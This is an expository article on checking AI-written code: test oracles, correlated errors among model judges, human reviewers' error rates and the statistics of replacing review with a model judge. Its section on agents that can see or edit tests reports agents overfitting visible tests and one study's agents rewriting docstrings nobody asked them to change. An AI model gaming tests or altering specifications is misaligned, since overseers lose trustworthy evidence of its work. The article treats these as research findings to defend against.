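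The requirement doesn't always determine whether code is correct. In PatchDiff, another study that Wu and colleagues describe, researchers looked for inputs on which accepted patches behaved differently from the developers' fixes. They inspected 77 of the suspicious patches and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct, and 51 uncertain. Labels for testing an oracle therefore need an "uncertain" category, and someone with authority over the product has to decide the uncertain cases that matter.

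The best remedy is often to add a sentence to the requirement. When Zhang and colleagues stated the missing requirement in a task description, the small model solved the task an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts. In one task, adding one sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven.

### When the code and the test share a mistake

An oracle can pass all these checks on old code and still fail on a new feature, if the model that writes the test misreads the requirement in the same way as the model that writes the code. For example, a shop's requirement might say that orders over $100 ship free. A model that takes this to include orders of exactly $100 could write:

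```python
def ships_free(total):
    return total >= 100

assert ships_free(100) == True
```

Suppose the code uses `>=` where it should use `>`, and a test expects the resulting wrong output. The test passes, and mutation testing makes it look even better, because the test kills the mutant that changes `>=` to `>`, which is the correct program. Mutation testing shows whether tests would detect a change to the code, which is useful only if the code was right to begin with.

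Having one person or model write the code and another write the test should help, if the two make different mistakes. Engineers relied on this idea long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. Some engineers also argued that two separate versions could test each other on huge numbers of inputs, without anyone checking the answers they agreed on.

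In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a carefully checked reference program.

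Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a weak grasp of geometry rather than to an unclear specification.

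Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it. But a recent repeat with coding agents gave a similar result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to five agent systems running 23 models, in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many made the same mistake of computing the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

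### How often different models fail together

Ron's group used a single specification, whereas Nogueira and colleagues had 12 models solve 224 problems in five languages and compared which tests each solution failed. About 66% of pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than chance would predict on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on edge cases. This is a problem for testing because a second opinion would be most useful on edge cases.

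They also found that a majority vote among three solutions gave 43% of the improvement it would have given if the solutions had failed independently, and only 27% if all three came from the same model. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. Telling a model to act as a sceptical tester therefore probably does much less to avoid shared mistakes than using a different model.

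Most of these models were small or already old by 2026. The stronger ones failed on more distinctive inputs than the weaker ones, but solutions by the same strong model still tended to fail on the same inputs.

### What three agreeing judges are worth

The same problem affects model judges. Imagine two judges that each accept 10% of defective patches. If their errors are independent, both accept the same defective patch 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the figure is

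0.1 × 0.1 + 0.39 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.045,

or 4.5%. Put differently, when the first judge misses a defect, the second misses it 45% of the time.

The 0.39 is a measured value. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* the average correlation:

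effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

For three judges this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391), or about 1.7 votes. For nine it gives 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. The panel of nine was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

This task was not about code, and people often disagree about such sentences, so errors may be correlated differently among judges of code. A team can measure the correlation among its own judges by recording each judge's errors during the checks with correct versions, mutants and past bugs. The formula assumes that all pairs of judges are about equally correlated.

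### Tests by consensus

Several tools try to get better tests by having models discuss them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination to Consensus*, describe one called CANDOR, which works as follows:

1. Models write tests from the source code, with expected values that may be wrong.
2. Three "panelists" separately compare each expected value with a written description of the program.
3. Another model summarises each panelist's reasoning, and a final one decides whether to change the value.

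In the researchers' example, a program should square some numbers in a list, cube others and add everything up. Because of a bug, it never cubes anything. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the first model copied the bug and gave 27 as the expected output. The panel used the description to correct this to 147.

Replacing the panel of three with a single panelist reduced the share of correct expected values by at least 6.7 percentage points. But all three panelists run the same model, so if the description is easy to misread, they may well all misread it. The researchers tried up to five panelists and saw no significant improvement beyond three, as one would expect if copies of a model repeat each other's errors.

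Voting gave similar results in Ron and colleagues' experiment. They tried every group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote. Much of the gain came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times. Some groups still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their members had the same fault.

Consensus is therefore a reasonable way to remove a model's occasional slips, but it is weak evidence that the models understood the requirement. Disagreement is more informative, and a team can use it to choose which cases to escalate. The team probably gains more from basing verdicts on different kinds of evidence than from adding judges. A test written from the requirement, a comparison with an older program and a metamorphic relation are less likely to share a mistake than three judges reading the same paragraph.

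### Agents that can see or edit the tests

A coding agent usually runs tests while it works and revises its code until they pass. This is useful, but those tests are then no longer independent evidence about the result. The table shows how often patches passed one set of tests and then failed a further check. The last row comes from Zhang and colleagues, and the others come from studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed.

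| Patches that passed | Further check | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on model-written tests | Withheld tests | 50 of 229 (22%) |
| The same, after revising code in response to the tests | Withheld tests | 64 of 251 (25%) |
| GPT-4o, on model-written tests | Withheld tests | 58 of 176 (33%) |
| The same, after revising code in response to the tests | Withheld tests | 71 of 198 (36%) |
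| Three systems, on SWE-bench Verified | All of the developers' tests | 68 of 877 (8%) |
| Many systems, on SWE-bench Verified | Strengthened tests | 2,184 of 11,041 (20%) |
| A small model, on SWE-Gym | An input that exposes a fault | 26% of 1,854 |

The rates aren't comparable, because the tasks and checks differ. Some of the rejected patches may also have been correct. The researchers who strengthened the SWE-bench tests first had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks, because those tests required details of the developers' own fix.

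The rows on revision are the most relevant to coding agents. For each model, revising the code produced 22 more patches that passed the visible tests. But the number that passed the visible tests and failed the withheld ones rose by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o, so more than half of the apparent gain was not real. These are old models, and newer ones may do better.

For this reason, a team should hold out some tests, as the company StrongDM does with its "scenarios". Wu and colleagues count a test as held out only if the agent sees neither the test nor its results until it has chosen its final patch. Repeated pass-or-fail results can guide an agent even if it never reads the test. Once a team reports a held-out failure to the agent, that test becomes an ordinary regression test, and the team needs a new one for the next final check.

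Hiding tests works less well when the code is public. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce fixes or task details from SWE-bench Verified that they had seen in training. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible. A trial on a team's own recent code is therefore a better test of an oracle than its score on a public benchmark.

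The agent should not be able to change the tests or the specification either. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) measured how often agents make changes that nobody asked for. When the task was to fill in a missing function, smolagents running GPT-5 altered the function's docstring in 50.5% of cases, and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 2.2%. The study didn't measure changes to tests, but a docstring is often the specification that tests are based on, so an agent that rewrites it can change what later tests check. A team can prevent this by write-protecting the tests and specifications and having a person approve any change to them.

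### What a passing test shows

Wu and colleagues propose recording five things about every verdict on a patch. The table lists them as questions about a case in which an agent has fixed `isLeapYear` and all the tests pass.

| Dimension | Question | An answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Who wrote the tests, and could the agent see them or their results? | The agent wrote them after its fix |
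| Behavioural scope | Which inputs and behaviours did they check? | Only the year 1900 |
| Oracle basis and dependence | Where did the expected values come from? | A docstring that the same model had written |
| Execution integrity | Which tests ran, and how did the software treat skipped tests, errors and timeouts? | It counted a skipped test as a pass |
| Label adjudication | Who settled disagreements, and on what grounds? | Someone deleted a failing test without consulting the calendar rule |

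A good answer to one of the five questions doesn't make up for a bad answer to another, so the answers can't be added up into a score. For example, testing a thousand different years is of little use if every expected value comes from the faulty function.

If the answers to all five were good, the team could say that the new function follows the written calendar rule for the years tested. To say more, the team would need to test more years or argue that the remaining ones behave the same way. Wu and colleagues have not yet tested whether two people would fill in the record alike, or whether using it saves reviewers any work.

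## What human reviewers catch and miss

Much of the advice so far relies on a person checking the model's work. Konstantinou and colleagues, for example, concluded that people need to inspect every assertion a model suggests. Inspection only helps if people can tell wrong assertions from right ones, and in experiments they often could not. A team deciding whether a model is good enough to replace its reviewers needs to know the reviewers' error rates as well as the model's.

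### Recognising a wrong assertion

The most direct evidence comes from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), a study of 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer saw ten short functions with docstrings, each paired with an assertion written by an older OpenAI model. The programmers could assume the code was correct and had to decide whether the assertion described it correctly. Half of the assertions were wrong.

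The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones. At these rates, if a model wrote 100 assertions and 10 were wrong, reviewers would approve about 5 of the wrong ones and reject about 23 correct ones. The programmers rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so these ratings don't help identify their mistakes.

One function returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. This was the wrong assertion, where `ret` is the function's result:

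```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion's right-hand side gives [1, 1] because 1 occurs twice in the first list. The assertion therefore fails on a correct result. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

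Programmers who caught a wrong assertion spent 123 seconds on it on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it. Experience with Python or with writing assertions made no measurable difference, and neither did a comment explaining the assertion. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions led to more mistakes than exact comments did, and made people more confident than having no comment. Explanations from model judges may therefore help reviewers less than expected.

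Kaufman's group also asked ten programmers to think aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where they rejected an assertion, they had worked through an example on which it failed, mostly to confirm a suspicion. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

Older studies found similar problems when people reviewed assertions that did not come from language models. *Understanding User Understanding* (Staats, Hong and colleagues, 2012) tested whether 30 people could tell correct from incorrect rules that a tool called Daikon had inferred from program runs. On average, participants misjudged 26–59% of the incorrect rules and 9–32% of the correct ones, depending on the program.

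Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement*, gave 39 participants the harder task of deciding whether an assertion was too strict, too weak or neither. They were right 29% of the time and answered "I don't know" 22% of the time. The six professional developers did better, with 17 right answers out of 36, but they too recognised good assertions (6 of 7) much more often than they identified what was wrong with faulty ones (11 of 29).

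In all three studies, the participants judged unfamiliar code in a short time, and a developer who knows the project may do better. However, the participants could compare each assertion with code they were told to trust. That comparison doesn't help with a fault-enforcing test, so a reviewer can check the test only against the requirement and might catch even fewer mistakes.

### Finding defects in code

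Judging code directly isn't obviously easier. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 programmers a description of a short function and five model-written versions of it, only one of which was correct. The programmers had 15 minutes per task and could run the code, but they picked the right version only 40% of the time. On one task, two programmers guessed which version was right and then tested only some of the five.

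Reviewers in large projects also miss serious defects. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) identified 374 cases in which reviewers approved a change to Google's Chromium OS that introduced a security vulnerability. This count doesn't give a miss rate, because it leaves out the vulnerabilities that reviewers caught.

Human verdicts also depend on more than the code. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels about the author. The engineers rated identical code slightly worse when the label said a junior engineer had written it. A label saying the author had used AI made no measurable difference to their ratings or the number of comments they left. Three of the four pieces contained planted bugs, but some engineers left no comments on them,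 so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment.

An experiment's average may be a poor estimate of how a particular reviewer will perform. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites earlier research in which reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found. Experience did not help in Kaufman's study, but that study measured general programming experience, not knowledge of a particular project.

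### When the reviewer sees the model's answer first

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer because the machine has offered it. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, studied how a model's review affects a human one. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, including logic bugs, duplicated code and misleading documentation. Then 29 developers carried out 72 reviews under three conditions:

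- They worked without help.
- They started from a review by GPT-4.
- They started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had prepared it themselves but presented it as automatic.

The developers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 raised, which isn't necessarily a mistake, since many may have been real. It is more worrying that developers who started from a model's review mostly stayed with the places it mentioned, whereas those working alone commented on many different parts of the code. Those who started from a review reported more minor problems, but not a greater number of serious ones. Even the complete review saved no time, because people still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

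A reviewer who checks only the code the model flagged can't catch problems the model missed elsewhere. If a team wants human review to be a separate check, the reviewer should probably read the code before seeing the model's comments.

Reviewers can also miss errors because they lose attention. In tasks such as baggage screening, psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. There is little direct evidence of this effect in software. Participants in a pilot for Kaufman's study began to lose attention after ten assertions, but that finding concerns the length of the task, not the rarity of errors. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias and fatigue among the effects of AI-written pull requests that still need controlled studies.

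If the effect carries over to code review, the experiments above may overstate how well human reviewers perform, because so many of the items were wrong. Reviewers would also catch a smaller share of the remaining defects as models improve.

### More code to review

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured code review in open-source AI projects on GitHub. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, regular contributors increased the amount of code they submitted by a median of 183%. People other than the author still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. The review rate fell below 30% among the heavily automated contributors that the study calls "fleet operators".

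Human comments per thousand lines also declined. Reviewers may have paid less attention, or the newer code may have needed fewer comments per line. The study did not measure how many defects reviewers missed.

Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) attributed the heavier workload to more and larger pull requests, poor quality, and contributors who took too little responsibility for what they submitted. Those who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up. AI review may still help, since the most overloaded teams may be the most likely to adopt it.

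Hurried reviews may also make people worse at reviewing later, because reviewers learn less when they hurry. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) proposes this in a theory built from developers' published opinions. The idea is plausible, but opinions can't establish how large the effect is.

### What review provides besides finding defects

*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* summarises interviews which found that the main goal of code review is finding defects, but that developers also want to share knowledge and discuss other solutions. Review makes a project less dependent on whoever wrote each part. If an agent writes a change and a model approves it, the team may have nobody who understands the code well enough to fix it.

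Review can also bring out what the author intended. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) uses the term "intent debt", which it credits to Storey, for unwritten goals that people and AI agents need to know to develop the system further. Suppose a reviewer asks why an online shop charges shipping on an order of exactly $100. The answer may reveal a rule that belongs in the specification, where later tests can use it. A model can generate the same question, but someone who knows the shop's intended policy still has to answer it.

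Teams may want models to judge whether code and its documentation are clear enough for the next developer. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined how well models rate code summaries, commit messages (the notes that describe a change) and readability. It used the best model judge from each of three published studies: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral Large.

These qualities have no objectively correct rating, so researchers usually combine several people's ratings into one label, such as the median, and measure how closely the judge agrees with it. Comparing this score with how closely individual people agree with one another gives the judge an advantage, because a median evens out personal quirks and is easier to agree with than a single person's rating. He, Shan and colleagues gave people the same advantage by comparing each rater with the median of the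 others. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Where there are two figures, they are for Java and Python.

| Quality rated | Model judge | Held-out person |
|---|---|---|
| Summary covers what the code does | 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.75 |
| Summary is concise | 0.45 / 0.32 | 0.56 / 0.54 |
| Summary is fluent | 0.22 / 0.41 | 0.52 / 0.56 |
| Commit message says what changed | 0.41 | 0.65 |
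| Commit message says why | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Code is readable | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The model judges scored below the held-out person in every row. The gap was very small on the reasons behind a change, and the gap on readability could be due to chance. The usual comparison would have put the model ahead on readability, because agreement between individual people was only 0.23.

Selecting items because certain raters disagreed about them makes those raters look unreliable and anyone else look better by comparison. A model judge can therefore seem to beat people on the items they dispute most. GPT-4-turbo appeared to do so when rating how well disputed summaries covered the code, but a person put in the model's place had a similar lead over the other raters.

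Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better than the original judges. Two systems that combine several model judgments did about as well as people on readability, but not on most of the other qualities.

All of these ratings are matters of opinion, so the study doesn't show that people are better than models at deciding whether code is correct. A test or a written requirement can settle whether isLeapYear should return False for 1900, even if most reviewers get it wrong.

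### Confirming examples instead of reading code

People may do better if they judge what a program should do in one particular case. Fakhoury's group tested this with a tool called TiCoder. It generates several versions of a function and some tests, then asks the user whether a particular test should pass. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. The tool could ask whether this is right:

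```python
find_First_Missing([1, 2, 4, 6]) == 0
```

If the user says yes, the tool removes every version that gives a different answer. After two such questions, programmers correctly chose a version or said that none was correct 84% of the time, compared with 40% when they had only the code. They also found the work less demanding and took no longer.

When they had to supply the expected output themselves, they were right 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than 40%. On the example above, everyone who saw the answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to work it out answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had suggested it. A wrong answer makes the tool remove the correct program, so users need a way to skip a question.

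The study had 15 participants and three tasks, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The researchers also chose tests that exposed at least one faulty version of the code. In normal use, TiCoder prioritizes tests on which the versions disagree. If every version omits the century rule for leap years, they all wrongly treat 1900 as a leap year, and TiCoder would not prioritize a test for it. A person can add such cases by checking the requirement.

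Later work also supports giving people concrete cases. *TerzoN* (Davis, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows crashes, examples and general properties together. In a randomised trial with 14 professional engineers, those who used it exposed 72% more bugs and worked 16% faster than those who used fast-check, a popular testing tool. The trial compared whole tools, so it doesn't show how much the examples contributed.

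Counterexamples seem to help with assertions too. In a second experiment by Jahangirova and colleagues, 29 other people tried to repair faulty assertions. People with a tool that showed them cases where the assertion gave the wrong verdict fully corrected 33%, compared with 21% for those without it.

How a question is worded may also matter. *Are Query-Based Ontology Debuggers Really Helping Knowledge Engineers?* (2019) studied people who wrote test cases for ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a field. Their statements about what must not follow from the ontology were wrong 24% of the time, compared with 10% for statements about what must follow. It may therefore be better to ask people to confirm what should happen, though they may also be inclined to say yes.

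### Is a weak human check worth keeping?

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection. It cites research at Microsoft which concluded that reviews rarely catch deep logic errors and are mainly valuable for sharing knowledge and making code easier to maintain. The experiments on assertions fit this argument, since someone who spends a minute and a half on each assertion and accepts half of the wrong ones is a weak safeguard. A required approval can also make code seem more thoroughly checked than it was.

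An inaccurate human reviewer can still be useful if their mistakes differ from the model's, and the same is true of a second model judge. A person who misses half of all defects would catch about half of those the model accepts if their mistakes are independent of the model's, but perhaps none if both miss the same plausible-looking bugs.

There is some reason to expect human and AI reviewers to catch different bugs. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run, including a missing century rule in a leap-year function. Other bugs broke the conventions of a particular field, such as how insurers prorate premiums. AI reviewers' detection rates for these bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. An insurance specialist might notice the premium bug at once, but the experiment had no human reviewers. The model could also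 use the convention if the specialist wrote it down.

Human review is therefore most worth keeping when the reviewer knows something that isn't in the specification and forms an opinion before seeing the model's, and least worth keeping when the reviewer skims unfamiliar code that a model has already approved. A team can test its reviewers the way it would test a model judge, by checking whether they catch past bugs that the judge accepted.

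## Working out how much human review can be removed

Suppose a model judge reviews every change to a project, people check only the changes it rejects, and the team merges the rest. The number of defects that get through and the time people spend on false alarms both depend on the judge's error rates and on the share of changes that are defective. That share can matter as much as the error rates, but it is easy to forget to measure it.

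### Counting alarms and misses

Let D be the number of defective changes and C the number of correct ones. Let m be the false acceptance rate and f the false rejection rate. Every change then falls into one of four groups:

| | Defective changes | Correct changes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge rejects | Real alarms: D × (1 − m) | False alarms: C × f |
| Judge accepts | Misses: D × m | Correct acceptances: C × (1 − f) |

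A team can work out the figures it needs from these four numbers:

- share of alarms that are real = real alarms / (real alarms + false alarms)
- share of accepted changes that are defective = misses / (misses + correct acceptances)
- total cost = misses × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

For short programs, Farrag's best estimates were 3.7% false rejection and 1.0% false acceptance when the models gave only a verdict. For patches to larger projects, Guo and colleagues' system rejected 76% of the defective patches and 66% of the good ones when it had no official tests. Their published figures imply that it rejected 68 of 89 defective patches, accepted 15 and left 6 undecided, and that it rejected 21 of 32 good patches, accepted 4 and left 7 undecided.

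The table applies these rates to 1,000 changes:

| | Short programs, 100 defective | Short programs, 10 defective | Project patches, 100 defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 99 | 9.9 | 76 |
| False alarms | 33 | 37 | 591 |
| Misses | 1 | 0.1 | 17 |
| Correct acceptances | 867 | 953 | 112 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0 | 204 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 75% | 21% | 11% |
| Share of accepted changes that are defective | 0.1% | 0.01% | 13% |

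The first two columns describe the same judge. About three in four of its alarms are real when 100 changes are defective, but only about one in five is real when 10 are, because there are more correct changes to reject by mistake. The judge is still useful in the second case, since people look at 47 changes instead of 1,000 and find nearly all the bugs. But a developer who sees repeated false alarms may start dismissing alarms without much thought.

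That would undo much of the benefit, because a defect is missed when a developer dismisses the real alarm for it. The programmers in Kaufman's study approved about half of the wrong assertions they saw. If developers dismissed real alarms that often, about 50 of the 100 defects in the first column would get through instead of 1.

In the third column, the judge saves very little work, because people would still have to review the 871 changes it rejected or left undecided. The changes it accepted would be defective slightly more often than changes in general (13% against 10%), so acceptance is no evidence that a patch is good. The 13% is a rough estimate because the system accepted only 19 patches in the study, but the results give no support for merging accepted patches without review.

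The rates for short programs therefore can't be applied to a repository. Farrag limits them to short, self-contained functions. A team that used the 1.0% figure for its repository would expect to miss 1 defect in 100, when it could actually miss 17 or more.

Incorrect labels can also distort the result. Farrag calculates that if 10% of programs are defective, 35% of the judge's rejections would be false when it also gives an explanation and a fix. With the labels from before the final correction, the figure would be 59%, even though nearly all the verdicts are the same.

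### Weighing misses against false alarms

Asking the model for an explanation and a fix raised the false rejection rate from 3.7% to 5.9% and lowered the false acceptance rate from 1.0% to 0.8%. For 1,000 changes, 100 of them defective, the longer prompt would produce about 20 more false rejections and 0.2 fewer false acceptances. On these numbers alone, it is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is at least 99 times as harmful as a false rejection. If only 10 of the 1,000 changes were defective, a false acceptance would have to be about 1,100 times as harmful.

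A false alarm might take a developer ten minutes. A miss would then have to be as bad as losing more than 16 hours of developer time in the first case and about 180 hours in the second. A fault that takes down a payment system could easily be that bad, but a misaligned button would not be. The calculation leaves out the time a good explanation saves the developer. The 0.2-point difference in false acceptance is also small enough to be due to chance.

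### Why overall accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. If 10 of 1,000 changes are defective, the judge for short programs is 96.3% accurate, while a judge that accepts everything is 99% accurate but catches none of the defective changes.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the share of defective items that a judge rejects and the share of correct items that it accepts. On this measure, the short-program judge scores about 98% and the judge that accepts everything scores 50%, however rare defects are. Youden's J, a related measure, adds the two shares and subtracts 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. The short-program judge scores 0.95, and Guo's system scores about 0.11 if undecided patches count as not rejected.

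A single score still doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes. If one judge catches 99% of defects and rejects 20% of correct changes, and another catches 80% and rejects 1%, both have a balanced accuracy of 89.5%. On 1,000 changes with 10 defective, the first gives 198 false alarms and misses almost no defects, while the second gives about 10 false alarms and misses 2 defects. A team should ask for both error rates and put them into the cost formula.

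### How many known defects a trial needs

A team that tries out a judge on 20 past bugs and sees it catch all of them has learned less than it may think. The judge could still miss a fairly large share of defects and have been lucky. If it misses a share p of defects, the chance that it catches all of n independent ones is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

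p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this formula, which is roughly 3/n, for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. Here, n is the number of defects tested. If the model misses none of 20 defects, its miss rate could still be as high as 14%. That upper limit falls to 3% after 100 defects with no misses, and to 1% after 300.

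If the judge misses one defect, the team needs 473 defects in total to show that the miss rate is at most 1%, or 628 if it misses two. A good judge can also fail the trial, since one with a true miss rate of 0.2% has only a 55% chance of catching all 300 defects.

Random sampling is a poor way to find these defects when they are rare. If 1% of changes are defective, a team would have to check about 30,000 random changes to find 300 defective ones. A random sample of 300 changes would contain about three. Even if the model caught all three, its miss rate could plausibly be as high as 63%. The same sample gives a fairly good estimate of the false rejection rate, since nearly all the changes are correct.

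A team therefore has to collect defects deliberately, from past bugs, reverted changes and mutants, and the result applies only to defects like those collected. Near-duplicates add less evidence than unrelated defects. Farrag found that the 533 pairs of programs from MBPP covered only 91 different requirements. Similarly, 300 mutants of ten functions are much weaker evidence than 300 unrelated bugs.

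### Estimating the defect rate from the judge's alarms

Teams may also want to use a judge to track quality, for instance to report what share of an agent's changes are defective. The share the judge rejects is a biased estimate of this. In the second column of the table, the judge rejects 4.7% of changes, but only 1% of all changes are defective.

The Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 for medical screening tests, corrects for this. The share of changes that the judge rejects consists of real and false alarms. If d is the true share of defective changes, then

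share rejected = d × (1 − m) + (1 − d) × f

and solving for d gives

d = (share rejected − f) / (1 − m − f)

For the example, this is (0.047 − 0.037) / (1 − 0.010 − 0.037) = 0.010 / 0.953, or about 1%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for model judges, together with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates. That uncertainty can be large. If a team estimated the 3.7% false rejection rate from 300 correct programs, of which the judge rejected 11, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 6.5%. The corrected defect rate would be 2.7% at the lower end of that range and negative at the upper end. A negative defect rate is impossible, and means only that false alarms alone could account for all the alarms.

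*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) ran into this problem when it estimated one of its error rates from only three labelled examples. Three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports negative rates as zero, which is a sensible convention, but a reported zero doesn't show that there are no defects.

The denominator, 1 − m − f, is Youden's J, which is close to zero for a weak judge and makes the correction very unstable. With Guo's system, an error of one percentage point in the estimated false rejection rate changes the corrected defect rate by about eight percentage points.

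People have to label examples to measure the judge's error rates, so Lee and colleagues also ask when using the judge is better than labelling a random sample of changes and counting the defects directly. According to their formula, the corrected estimate from the short-program judge is more precise than a direct count with the same number of human labels only when at least about 4% of the changes are defective. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's choices between two chatbot answers, was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone.

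The formula allows the share of defective changes to differ between the labelled examples and the new ones, but it assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. In one comparison of the two models' accuracy on biology, using the same error rates for both gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Error rates measured on code written by people may therefore not hold for code written by an agent.

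Even a perfect correction estimates only how many changes are defective, not which ones, so it can't replace a reviewer who decides whether to merge a particular change.

### Escalating uncertain cases

A team can let the model decide only the cases in which it is confident and send the rest to a person. In *More with Less* (2026), a model checked 999 translations of scientific programs and gave a confidence score with each verdict. Only 57 scores were below 0.8, so checking those by hand would take little time. This count doesn't show how many of the other 942 verdicts were wrong. A threshold is useful only if the model is right more often when it is more confident, and models are often overconfident.

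Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose the threshold from human verdicts, as follows:

1. People judge a set of examples, and the model judges the same ones with a confidence score for each.
2. Starting with a very high threshold, software counts how often the model disagrees with people on the examples above it. From this count it calculates the highest disagreement rate that is still plausible.
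3. It lowers the threshold step by step and stops before this upper limit exceeds the target.
4. On new cases, the model gives a verdict only if its confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger model, and if that model isn't confident either, the system gives no verdict.

The method guarantees that, in at least 90% of such calibrations, the judge agrees with people at the target rate or better on the cases it decides. The method measures the judge's confidence by prompting it several times with examples of different people's choices and checking how consistent its answers are.

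The method was tested on pairs of summaries, using 500 human-labelled examples and a target of 90% agreement. In 1,000 random splits of the data, it met the target 91% of the time and decided 56% of the cases. A simpler rule, trusting GPT-4 whenever it gave its choice a probability of at least 90%, decided 90% of the cases but met the target in only 42% of the splits.

The undecided cases were also harder for people. On chatbot answers, an average of 82% of people chose the majority answer when the system left a case undecided, compared with 90% when it reached a decision. A team that escalates 10% of its changes can therefore expect to save less than 90% of its reviewers' time.

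### What the guarantees cover

These guarantees are about agreement with people. If the people who labelled the examples approved half of the wrong assertions, a judge that agrees with them will approve many of them too. For code, it is better to calibrate the judge against tests or adjudicated past bugs where they exist.

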